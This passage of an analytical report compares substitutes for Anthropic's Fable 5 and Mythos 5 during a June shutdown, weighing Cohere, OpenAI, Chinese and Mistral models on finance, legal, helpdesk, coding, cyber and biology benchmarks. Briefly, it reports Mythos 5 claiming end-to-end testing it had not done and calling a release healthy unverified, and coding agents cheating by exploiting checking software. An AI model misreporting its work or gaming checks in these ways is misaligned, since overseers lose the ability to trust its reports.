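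Cohere also tested Command A+ inside North, its workplace software, on three kinds of work that its customers actually do:

- In question answering, the model had to search connected cloud storage for the answer to a business question. Accuracy improved by 20% over Command A Reasoning, Cohere's previous reasoning model.
- In data analysis, it had to work on spreadsheets that a user had uploaded. Quality improved by 32%.
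- In the memory test, it had to use information stored in an earlier session to answer questions in a later one. The score rose from 39% to 54%.

These tests resemble office work more than most public benchmarks do, but they compare Cohere only with itself. A 20% improvement could mean a rise from 50 to 60 or from 75 to 90, so a buyer can't tell from it how well the model performs. The memory scores are more informative, and 54% is low for a feature employees would expect to rely on. A language model graded all three tests, and it may give high marks to a confident, tidy answer that an accountant would reject.

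The tests gave existing North customers a good reason to upgrade. They are almost no help in predicting whether Command A+ would be good enough for a Fable 5 customer, because they did not include Fable 5 or Opus 4.8.

### Financial and legal analysis

Anthropic promoted Fable 5 for finance at launch, reporting that it had the highest score of any model on a test of senior-level financial reasoning from Hebbia, a company that makes AI software for analysing documents. Anthropic also reported that the trading firm IMC found Fable 5 "aced" nearly all of its trading-analysis tests. It gave no scores for either set of tests, so it is hard to tell how large the model's lead was.

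In a test described in the system card, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 each attempted 294 tasks that Anthropic wrote to reflect the work of finance professionals, such as building a valuation or auditing a financial model. Opus 4.8 also judged the results, and it preferred Fable 5's work to its own 74% of the time. Any bias towards its own style would have lowered that figure, which makes the result a little more convincing. But Anthropic wrote the test and used its own model as the judge, so the test has much the same weakness as Cohere's North tests.

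The models scored much closer together on Vals AI's independent Finance Agent test, which has them research questions in the official filings of American public companies. Fable 5 scored 56.3%, Opus 4.8 53.9% and GPT-5.5 51.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash beat all three. Both results can be right, because looking up figures in filings is a narrower job than producing a complete valuation, and Fable 5's advantage seems to have been larger on bigger pieces of work. An analyst who mostly looked things up lost little by returning to Opus 4.8.

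These finance tests have no usable scores for Command A+, but Vals AI tested an earlier model, Command A, in March 2025. It came tenth of 22 models on CorpFin, a test of questions about corporate finance documents, and 23rd of 28 on tax questions. On LegalBench, a collection of mostly short legal reasoning tasks, it scored 78.7%. Fable 5 scored 88.6% in June 2026, the best result of any model, so Command A made nearly twice as many mistakes. Command A+ was probably at least as good as Command A, since Cohere had improved its models in most areas over those fourteen months. It could have been adequate for sorting contract clauses by type, with a lawyer reviewing the doubtful ones.

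Even Anthropic's Fable 5 failed most of the complete legal assignments in a test built by the legal software company Harvey. Each task gives the model a short request, like one from a partner to a junior lawyer, and a folder of emails, templates and client files. The model passes only if it meets every one of an expert's criteria, typically about 56. On Harvey's private tasks, Fable 5 passed 13.3%, Opus 4.8 10.4% and GPT-5.5 2.1%. On the public tasks, Mythos 5 met 92% of the individual criteria, which means it missed four or five in a typical assignment.

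A law firm using Fable 5 for this work already had to review all of the model's output. That review would almost certainly have taken longer with Command A+, because the work depends on reading long documents and Command A+ was weaker at that.

### Customer service

Cohere's most impressive result is on **τ²-Bench Telecom**, a simulated helpdesk for a phone company. Cohere's model plays the support agent and another language model plays the customer. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* calls the set-up "dual-control" because both sides can use tools. For example, the agent might check an account, but only the customer can change a setting on the phone. The agent therefore has to give clear instructions, find out what happened and decide what to try next.

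Cohere reports that Command A Reasoning scored 37% on this test and Command A+ scored 85%. The independent figure for Command A+ seems to be slightly lower, since Opper lists 81%, again apparently from Artificial Analysis.

By June, however, other developers had almost finished with the test:

| Model | Country | τ²-Bench Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | 99.3% |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | China | 99.3% |
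| GPT-5.4 | United States | 98.9% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | France | 94.2% |
| Command A+ | Canada | 85% (Cohere), 81% (independent) |
| Command A Reasoning | Canada | 37% |

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has no section on the test. Opus 4.6 had come within a point of a perfect score four months earlier, which left little room to measure improvement, and Artificial Analysis replaced the test in its index in June 2026. Opus 4.8 would presumably have scored about as well as Opus 4.6.

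Failure rates matter more to a helpdesk than scores. In 1,000 such calls, Opus 4.6 would fail about 7 times, Mistral's model 58 times and Command A+ between 150 and 190 times. A company with staff ready to take over difficult calls might have accepted Command A+'s failure rate, especially if most customers asked simple questions about bills or opening hours. A company that had let Fable 5 handle calls alone could not have switched to Command A+ without hiring people or annoying many customers. Mistral's model was a better replacement from outside the United States, and so was Meituan's LongCat for buyers who could use a Chinese model.

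Response time also matters in a live conversation. Command A+ reasons before replying, so it took about 18 seconds to start its answer on Cohere's API in later measurements by Artificial Analysis. That is a long wait in a chat. Developers can turn the reasoning off, but the model would then probably do worse on the difficult calls.

### Forty-eight languages

Command A+ supports 48 languages, including every official language of the European Union. Command A Reasoning supports 23. The wider coverage is attractive for a public body that has to answer in Maltese or Estonian, but the body would still need to find out how good the answers are, and there is little published evidence on that.

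Cohere tested Command A+'s reasoning in other languages by translating a difficult American mathematics competition into Arabic, Japanese and Korean. LLM Stats lists scores of 90% in English and 86% on the translated version. The small drop suggests that the model reasons nearly as well in those languages as in English, although mathematics needs little vocabulary. Cohere also used its own translation model to produce the questions, so the wording may have been unusually easy for a Cohere model to follow. The company reported gains in translation across 50 language varieties too, but it had to create the Irish and Maltese parts of that test itself, and software, not human readers, scored the translations.

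Anthropic used different tests, including two that Cohere's research arm, Cohere Labs, had helped create. Mythos 5 averaged 93.2% on Global MMLU, which asks general-knowledge questions in 42 languages, and 90.5% on INCLUDE, which takes questions from local school and professional exams in 44 languages. INCLUDE is more useful for a foreign government because its questions depend on regional knowledge and are not translations from English. Cohere's announcement does not give Command A+'s score on either test. Cohere could easily have made a direct comparison, and a buyer should have asked for one.

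Cohere also changed how the model divides text into tokens. Developers often design this step mainly around English, so other languages need more tokens to express the same thing. Cohere reports that Command A+ was 20% more efficient than its predecessor in Arabic, 18% in Japanese and 16% in Korean. If these figures are reductions in the number of tokens, the same window holds 25% more Arabic text, about 22% more Japanese and about 19% more Korean. At the same number of tokens per second, the model would also finish an Arabic answer in 20% less time. These savings are useful to a customer paying for its own chips, but a 128,000-token window would still hold far less text than a million-token one.

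Command A+'s list of languages also has gaps. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on ten Indian languages and reported an average of 92.9% across those and English. Cohere Labs lists only five of the ten for Command A+: Bengali, Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu. Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi and Odia are missing. Embed 4 covered more languages than Command A+, so a company could have used Cohere to find passages in a language that Command A+ had not been trained to answer in. A bank in Mumbai with customers who write in Marathi would have had good reason to keep Opus 4.8 for replies, even if it used Cohere for search.

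## Writing software and running long tasks unattended

Fable 5's customers had the most to lose on software, where Cohere's models were weakest. Anthropic's claim that Fable 5's lead was larger on longer tasks rests largely on programming tests, and Command A+ did worse on those than on most other work. Cohere released North Mini Code, a small model for programmers, on the same day as Fable 5, and it was good enough for some of the shorter jobs.

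### What four tests ask a model to do

Programmers keep a project's code and its history in a repository. SWE-Bench Pro gives a model a repository and a description of a problem to solve by editing the code. Deng and Da (2025) collected 1,865 problems from 41 repositories for the benchmark. They estimate that a professional might need hours or days to solve one, often changing several files. The model gets credit only if its code passes the tests for that problem and breaks nothing that worked before. Widely used coding models scored below 45% when the benchmark came out in September 2025.

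The scores need careful interpretation. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a paper on a scientific AI model, changed the official test set-up because agents could otherwise look up the real solution in the repository's history. Passing the tests also doesn't mean the code is good.

FrontierCode is meant to measure that. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that the maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote for Cognition, spending more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers decided which faults would make them reject a change outright. A solution with any of those faults scores zero. Otherwise, it earns points for qualities such as readable code. Some checks are unusual. For example, if the model writes its own tests, Cognition runs them on the original faulty code, where they should fail.

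In one task, the model has to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The program's output was correct, but if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer treated this as a reason to reject the model's change.

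Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. They cover software engineering, system administration, data processing, model training and security, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark*. In one task, the model must train a small program to predict ratings from Yelp reviews. The program must be under 150 MB and at least 62% accurate on reviews it hasn't seen. A model must pass every automatic check to get credit for a task.

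GDPval-AA covers office work more broadly, with 220 tasks from 44 occupations. In one example from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the model has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band. The plan must show five musicians' microphones, amplifiers and speakers in the right places, with numbered lists of every input and output. Judges compare two models' work without knowing which model produced which, and Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings.

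### How far ahead Fable 5 was

Anthropic published these results in its system card of 9 June:

| Test | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 80% | 69.2% | 58.6% |
| FrontierCode, 50 hardest tasks | 29.3% | 13.4% | 5.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.3% | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| GDPval-AA (Elo, early June) | 1932 | 1890 | 1769 |

Mythos 5 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro (80.3%) and clearly higher on Terminal-Bench (88.0%). Fable 5's Terminal-Bench score was lower because its classifiers stopped it in 20.9% of attempts and Opus 4.8 finished the work. That rate is far above the 5% of sessions that Anthropic gave as the upper limit for ordinary use, probably because some of the tasks involve security.

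Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by less than two points on Terminal-Bench but scored more than twice as high on FrontierCode's hardest tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 failed to solve about 20 of every 100 problems, compared with 31 for Opus 4.8. When the code editor company Cursor tested models on its own coding tasks, Fable 5 scored 72.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 64.3%.

The Terminal-Bench gap also depends on the harness, the software that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results. Anthropic used a harness that rarely runs out of time. On the Terminal-Bench maintainers' leaderboard, Fable 5 scored 83.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.9%, both with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% with OpenAI's tool, and its difference from Fable 5 is within the margin of error. A customer whose work resembled these tasks could have moved to GPT-5.5 and probably noticed little difference.

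Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) reports a wider gap, with Fable 5 scoring 80.5% and Opus 4.8 scoring 71.9% in a harness called Terminus 2. Fable 5 was also cheaper in that harness, at $1.43 per task against $2.41, because Opus 4.8 used about four times as many tokens. Going back to Opus 4.8 halved the cost of running the Intelligence Index, but it would have raised the cost of these tasks by about two-thirds. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 cost only $0.97 per task and scored 69.7%, so some customers could have saved more by changing the harness than by changing the model.

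The best evidence on very long jobs comes from FrontierSWE, which gives a model 20 hours for each of 17 engineering problems. One of them is to build a database server that works with software written for PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The problems are too big to mark as right or wrong, so the benchmark ranks the models on measures such as speed or the share of functions that work. Fable 5's average rank was 2.12, clearly ahead of the two available American models, Opus 4.8 at 3.26 and GPT-5.5 at 3.94. Ranks don't show how much better the higher-ranked work was.

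### Command A+ on the same tests

Vals AI ran Command A+ on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the same harness as Fable 5, so this is the fairest direct comparison of their coding ability. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* allows another direct comparison, on office tasks, though the copy used here is from 3 June and Fable 5's rating is from its launch on 9 June.

| Model | Country | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (Vals AI) | GDPval-AA (Elo, early June) |
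|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | United States | 80.5% | 1932 |
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 76.4% | 1769 |
| Opus 4.8 | United States | 71.9% | 1890 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 67.8% | not yet released |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | China | 67.0% | not yet released |
| Qwen3.7 Max | China | 61.1% | 1546 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | China | 57.3% | 1571 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 53.6% | 1481 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | France | 39.0% | 1168 |
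| Command A+ | Canada | 17.6% | 919 |

Command A+ completed about 16 of the 89 terminal tasks, and Fable 5 completed about 72. Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored the same as Command A+ on the Intelligence Index, completed 39. Command A+ was therefore much worse at this work than a company would expect from its index score alone.

Fable 5 scores 1,013 Elo points above Command A+ on GDPval-AA, which implies that judges would prefer Command A+'s work about three times in a thousand. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the Elo formula is less reliable over such a wide gap, but judges would clearly prefer Fable 5's work nearly every time. They would also prefer Mistral's work to Cohere's about 81% of the time.

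Cohere improved quickly on Terminal-Bench Hard, an older and harder set of terminal tasks. VentureBeat reported that Command A+ scored 25%, up from 3% for Cohere's previous model. MEO Advisors' *Terminal-Bench Hard* (2026) lists Opus 4.8 at 58.3% and Qwen3.7 Max at 50.8% in early June. Command A+ still failed three in four tasks, so someone would need to check everything it does.

### Cohere's coding model

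North Mini Code is much smaller than Command A+. It has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token, with eight of its 128 experts active. Cohere's *Introducing North Mini Code* (2026) lists one H100 as the minimum hardware when each parameter is stored in 8 bits. The model then takes about 30 GB of the chip's memory, which leaves plenty of space for long inputs or several users. At spot prices, renting the chip for 30 days would cost about $1,800.

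The model can take in 256,000 tokens, twice as many as Command A+, and write up to 64,000. It has the same Apache 2.0 licence. Programmers could also try it free through Cohere's API or in OpenCode, an open-source coding tool. It reads only text, so it could not work from a screenshot of a broken web page.

Artificial Analysis gave Cohere's small model 33.4 on its Coding Index, a weighted average of Terminal-Bench Hard and SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.6 35B scored slightly higher, at 35.2. Cohere's flagship, Command A+, has a simple average of 31.5 on the same two tests, based on its published scores, so the small model was probably at least as good at programming. Mistral Medium 3.5's simple average is about 36.5. These averages ignore Artificial Analysis' weighting, so the small differences between the scores mean little.

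North Mini Code's result on SWE-bench Verified is easier to interpret. This benchmark is less difficult than SWE-Bench Pro and has 500 problems that human engineers have confirmed are solvable. Cohere reports in a longer technical account that North Mini Code solved 61.0% of them at the first attempt. Anthropic reports 95% for Fable 5 and 88.6% for Opus 4.8. North Mini Code therefore failed about eight times as often as Fable 5 and more than three times as often as Opus 4.8. The companies used different harnesses, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

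A cheap model can partly make up for this by trying again. Before its last stage of training, North Mini Code solved 80.2% of the problems at least once in ten attempts. A team could run ten attempts overnight and keep one that passed its tests, but those tests would have to be as good as the benchmark's. Otherwise, somebody would have to read the ten proposed fixes to find one that worked.

In the last stage of training, the model worked on programming and terminal tasks and received a reward only if its solution passed the tests and it used its tools correctly. Cohere says that the finished model made fewer failed tool calls and was less likely to keep repeating the same action. This would help with longer jobs, where a model that gets stuck can waste hours. But the training raised its score by only 3.0 points on SWE-bench and 7.9 on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, so the model was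 still far behind the leading ones.

### How errors build up, and how models fix them

If a model never recovers from mistakes, it finishes a 100-step job 37% of the time when it gets 99% of its steps right, and less than 1% of the time when it gets 95% right.

Real agents do better than this because they can detect mistakes, such as when a program crashes or a test fails, and try something else. If a model makes a mistake on a fraction e of its steps and repairs a fraction r of those mistakes, its chance of finishing 100 steps is (1 − e(1 − r))¹⁰⁰.

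| Steps right first time | No mistakes repaired | Half repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 8% | 61% |

A model that makes five times as many mistakes as another can be just as reliable if it repairs nine in ten of them and the other repairs only half. Customers have some control over how many mistakes get repaired, because thorough automatic tests give any model more chances to catch its errors. A company with such tests could therefore have switched to a weaker model with less loss of reliability than a company with few tests.

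The calculation still assumes that mistakes are independent, and many are not. A model that misunderstands the request at step three may carry out the next 97 steps perfectly and produce the wrong thing. It can also report success without checking. Anthropic's system card describes one case where Mythos 5 reported testing its work end to end when it had not, and another where it called a software release healthy without verifying it properly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so customers needed their own checks before the shutdown too.

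Some evidence on consistency comes from Toolathlon, a set of 108 office and data tasks that take about 20 turns each. Anthropic gave its models three attempts at every task:

| | Average success | Solved in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 61.7% | 55.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 59.9% | 48.1% |

If every attempt at every task had the same independent 61.7% chance of success, Fable 5 would have solved only about 23% of the tasks three times in a row. Roughly a quarter of the tasks are impossible as published, which explains part of the difference between that figure and the actual result. But even if success were spread evenly over only the remaining tasks, the expected figure would be only about 42%. Fable 5 could do some tasks reliably and others hardly ever, so a customer could find out which jobs were safe to give it.

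Opus 4.8 was almost as good on average but noticeably less consistent. A programmer who checks each result would barely notice the 1.8-point difference in average success, but the 7.5-point difference in consistency, shown in the last column, would matter more to a company that runs the same job unattended every night.

### Stripe's migration

Stripe tested Fable 5 before launch and, according to Anthropic, reported that the model completed a migration, a change that has to be made throughout a program, across 50 million lines of Ruby code in a day. Stripe estimated that a whole team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand.

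This is a customer's report published by the seller, not a controlled test. The announcement doesn't report how many mistakes the model made, how long Stripe's engineers spent preparing the job and reviewing the result, or how Opus 4.8 would have done on the same migration. The last omission matters most here because a customer who lost Fable 5 would probably have used another model. If Opus 4.8 could have finished in three days, losing Fable 5 would have delayed Stripe by two days rather than two months.

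The size of the program is also weaker evidence of the model's ability than it seems. At roughly ten tokens a line, 50 million lines come to 500 million tokens, or 500 times what Fable 5 can read at once. The model must have worked on the program in pieces, perhaps with many copies running at the same time. This approach suits migrations, which often repeat the same kind of edit in thousands of places. Stripe's result is good evidence that Fable 5 could save a well-prepared company a great deal of work, but it can't show how much of that saving depended on using Fable 5.

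### Which programming work could have moved

In FrontierCode's published scores, the gap between models depends on the difficulty of the task. Cognition reports averages for the 50 hardest tasks, the 100 hardest and all 150, so readers can estimate scores for the middle 50 and the easiest 50. Kimi K2.6 was the best open-weight model Cognition tested.

| FrontierCode tasks | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
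|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 50 | not published | about 87% | about 79% |
| Middle 50 | about 63% | about 55% | about 28% |
| Hardest 50 | 29.3% | 13.4% | 3.8% |

On an earlier version of FrontierCode, Kimi K2.6 was close to Opus 4.8 on the easiest tasks, scored half as much on the middle ones and achieved very little on the hardest. Cohere's models have no published scores on that version, but they would probably have fallen behind Opus on easier tasks than Kimi did. Opper lists Command A+ at 0% on the later FrontierCode 2.0.

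#### Functions, code review and small fixes

Cohere's models could have done this work if a programmer checked the results. Someone who asks for a single function can read it in a minute and reject it if it's wrong. Cohere built North Mini Code partly for code review. If the model misses a bug there, the result is no worse than having no automatic reviewer, as long as a person also reads the code.

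If a programmer needs ten minutes to spot and redo each failed fix, the SWE-bench Verified scores imply that 100 fixes would lead to six and a half hours of extra work with North Mini Code, about two hours with Opus 4.8 and 50 minutes with Fable 5. Most companies would have been better off with Opus 4.8. North Mini Code made sense for companies whose code could not leave their own machines, such as a defence contractor with one spare H100. If the contractor could use a Chinese model, Qwen3.6 35B was about as good.

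#### Repairs across many files

Neither of Cohere's models was a good replacement for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in writing software and running long tasks unattended. When repairing software, a model has to find every affected file, keep its changes consistent and avoid breaking anything else. Command A+ completed fewer than one in five of the terminal tasks. An engineer would often have finished a repair faster alone than by supervising the model.

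Chinese models came much closer. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 Code, which both came out around the start of the shutdown, scored within five points of Opus 4.8 on Vals AI's version of Terminal-Bench. Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026) shows that Google's Android team had added both to its coding benchmark by 8 July. A company could have used either to repair code that had good automatic tests, although Kimi K2.6's results on FrontierCode suggest that engineers might have rejected more of the code for poor quality. Buyers who refused both Chinese and American models could have used Mistral Medium 3.5, which completed more than twice as many terminal tasks as Command A+ but failed six in ten.

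#### Migrations that take days or weeks

By June, no model from outside the United States had been shown to do this work unattended, and the American models were not dependable either. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) tested leading coding agents on 20 very long tasks, with attempts averaging 27.2 million tokens. The agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks, and in 13.8% of attempts they tried to cheat, for example by exploiting the checking software. A company would have had to check the results of such work carefully whichever model it used.

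If a company had split a migration into thousands of small edits, each with its own test, even North Mini Code might have done a useful share of them. If it had gotten 60% of 10,000 edits right and the tests had caught the rest, engineers or a stronger model would have had 4,000 left to do. But someone would first have had to design the split and write the tests, which could have taken longer than the shutdown.

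In hindsight, a company that had planned a migration like Stripe's for 12 June would have done better to wait, unless the work was urgent. It could have started on 1 July and, if Stripe's experience is a guide, finished the next day. A team that started by hand on 12 June would have needed until the middle of August.

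## Cyber defence and biological research

Security teams that lost Mythos 5 had fewer alternatives than most Fable 5 customers did. In June, no developer outside the United States had a model close to Mythos 5 at finding software flaws and showing which ones were dangerous. Cohere had published no evidence that its models could do this work. Fable 5 customers lost very little in cyber security or biology, because Opus 4.8 had been answering most of those requests from the start.

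### What Project Glasswing's members did with the model

About 50 organisations joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing software flaws, when it began in April 2026. They included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published ten days before the order, announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists Australia, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Canada, where Cohere is based, among the new members' countries.

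Members had the model search their own code for flaws that an attacker could use. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, about 200 for each of the first 50 members. Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that the model had found in a single pass, according to The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo*. Many members also used the model to write fixes and to check new software before release. These results came from Mythos Preview, since Mythos 5 was available for only three days.

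Anthropic said the bottleneck had by then moved from finding flaws to verifying, reporting and fixing them. A company with a list of 200 serious flaws could have spent all nineteen days fixing them without finding more. The shutdown therefore probably harmed early members less than one would expect from the model's abilities, but members who had just joined had no such list to work through.

Some of the benefit also reached people who had no access. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, users in every country get the fix. A Korean phone company could benefit from American members' work on shared software, but those members were not going to search the company's private code on its behalf.

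### What Fable 5 had already handed over

Fable 5's classifiers were meant to catch any request that might help an attacker, including many that defenders also make. In one security test in Anthropic's system card, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 was nearly identical to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks and published no separate cyber scores for it.

Most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8 too. Dianne Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate science and security work would also be diverted. A biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 on 11 June could still use Opus 4.8 on 13 June.

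Some routine defensive work did reach Fable 5. In the case that led to the order, the model had identified several software flaws. Anthropic later found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. For this simpler work, customers had several possible replacements, including one from outside the US.

### How much of Mythos 5's work Opus 4.8 could do

The system card covers three kinds of security work that are useful to defenders:

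| Anthropic's test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |
| Finding a memory error without hints | 80.0% | 76.7% | 61.5% |
| Proving that a known Firefox flaw is exploitable | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |

Opus 4.8 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 when somebody had already described the flaw. Without hints, it found nothing on 38.5% of the targets, almost twice as many as Mythos 5. It hardly ever succeeded on the last task. That task matters to defenders because a team with hundreds of warnings needs to know which ones to fix first. With Opus 4.8, security staff would have had to do much more of that sorting themselves.

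Opus 4.8 also had cyber safeguards. For work that could help attackers as well as defenders, Anthropic recommended access through its Cyber Verification Program, which vets security professionals. A displaced team without that approval might have found the model less helpful than its scores suggest. Anthropic also sold Claude Security, which used Opus 4.8 to scan code and propose fixes.

These are Anthropic's own tests, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested early versions of Mythos 5 and reached a similar view. It found that the two Mythos models performed about equally well and that both were ahead of GPT-5.5 on AISI's hardest short tasks.

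GPT-5.5 was still the nearest alternative from another company. In AISI's earlier test, reported by Digital Today, it solved 71.4% of the hardest short tasks and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%. The order of the two models changed between AISI's reports, so the difference on short tasks was probably small. The gap was clearer on "The Last Ones", a 32-step exercise on a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos 5 completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two.

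OpenAI was also offering its security models to foreign governments. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that OpenAI offered the Commission access while Anthropic was still under pressure to admit EU bodies to Mythos. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, reported that by September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had turned ENISA away in June, but the agency's alternative came from another American company, so ENISA remained exposed to decisions made in Washington.

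### How far behind the Chinese models were

AISI measures how far an open-weight model is behind closed models by finding an older closed model that performs about as well and counting the months between their releases. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released the day after the order. It matched Opus 4.6, released in February, on 70 short tasks, but got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November, on simulated networks. It was therefore four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models during most of 2025.

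The four-month gap includes one of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded, which came in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 was at about the level of the models from just before that jump, and AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would make the same one. At the start of June, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, put the gap at five to seven months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Counting from April, that would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between September and November, too late for anyone displaced in June.

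The next strong Chinese model arrived two weeks after Fable 5 returned. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on The Last Ones:

| Model | Average progress, out of 32 steps |
|---|---|
| Leading American models | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | 11 |

Kimi K3 finished the whole exercise in one of ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that powers Google's Chrome browser, it never reached the most serious level of exploitation, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so those models' results reflect the capability a vetted Mythos 5 user would have had, and ordinary customers would have had less.

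GLM-5.2 could still have helped a defender with easier work. It matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty in the short tasks. Where both models succeeded every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. A company could also run GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which is useful when the output lists the company's own unrepaired weaknesses. But many of the foreign organisations in Glasswing ran essential services or worked for governments, and such buyers were the most likely to have rules against Chinese software.

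The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* judged that the best Chinese models were unlikely to match Mythos 5 in the near term, though they reportedly did most of what Fable 5 did. The British and American tests support the judgement about Mythos 5.

### What Cohere's science scores suggest

Cohere does not appear to have published any cyber or biology results for Command A+ by the end of June. The scores Artificial Analysis released with the model do not include any either. The closest result is its 76% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

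That score is a poor guide to security work. CAISI, the American testing centre, had run DeepSeek V4 Pro on both kinds of test in April:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Harder science problems (FrontierScience) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Security challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek's model was within six points of GPT-5.5 on both science tests but solved less than half as many security challenges (32%, which CAISI estimated from a sample). Command A+ was 14 points behind DeepSeek on GPQA Diamond and completed only about a quarter of the tasks on Terminal-Bench Hard. A model with these scores was unlikely to do well at finding unknown flaws.

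A security team could probably still have used Command A+, on machines it controlled, to summarise incoming reports of security flaws or draft notices to customers, but no one had joined Glasswing to do those tasks.

AISI and CAISI did not include Mistral's models in these evaluations. Buyers who refused both American and Chinese models therefore had no evidence from either body that any replacement would work, and would have had to run their own tests of the candidates, using flaws they had already found and fixed.

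### Biology

Anthropic made its strongest claims for Mythos 5 in biology, and its own staff produced nearly all the evidence. In a study of protein design, an early stage of drug development, the model chose where on a target protein a drug might attach, ran the design software and recovered from its failures. Nine of the 14 targets yielded strong candidates, which Anthropic was still investigating. The company's experts reported that the model made parts of their work about ten times faster. Anthropic did not report how many of the 14 targets Opus 4.8 could have handled, so the study does not show how much worse a laboratory would have done with Opus 4.8.

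In molecular biology, Anthropic's scientists compared pairs of hypotheses without knowing which model had written them, and preferred those from Mythos 5 about 80% of the time. The other hypotheses came from "Opus-class" models, which may have included versions older than Opus 4.8. Preferred hypotheses can still be wrong. An outside laboratory working independently on the same problem did find support for one of them, about a protein in the bacterium *E. coli*, but Anthropic does not say how many others had failed or were still untested.

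The system card gives more ordinary measurements:

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Data problems that human experts had solved | 83.9% | 80.4% |
| Data problems that human experts had not solved | 46.1% | 40.0% |
| Inferring a molecule's function from its structure | 87.2% | 79.0% |
| Organic chemistry | 90.1% | 86.2% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 66.7% | 59.6% |
| Answering questions from patents | 79.8% | 68.8% |

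Most of these gaps are under ten points, far smaller than the gap in proving that software flaws are exploitable. Opus 4.8 could have done most of the data analysis that a laboratory wanted help with. Mythos 5's advantage may have been greater on long projects. In one, it worked largely alone for more than a week, assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, and trained a small model that beat one recently published in *Science*. Anthropic gives no Opus 4.8 result for that project either.

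Few biologists outside Anthropic can have lost any of this on 12 June, because Anthropic had not yet opened its separate programme for a small number of biology researchers. It planned to do so "in the coming weeks". The order risked delaying a tool that biologists had been promised, and in the meantime they had the same Opus 4.8 answers as before.

Laboratories that needed a non-US substitute had better options than security teams, at least for answering questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as Opus 4.6 on both of CAISI's science tests. Command A+ got more than twice as many GPQA questions wrong as DeepSeek's model. Cohere's model was a more plausible choice for searching a laboratory's own papers and citing the relevant passages than for proposing what to investigate next.

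### When organisations abroad got Mythos 5

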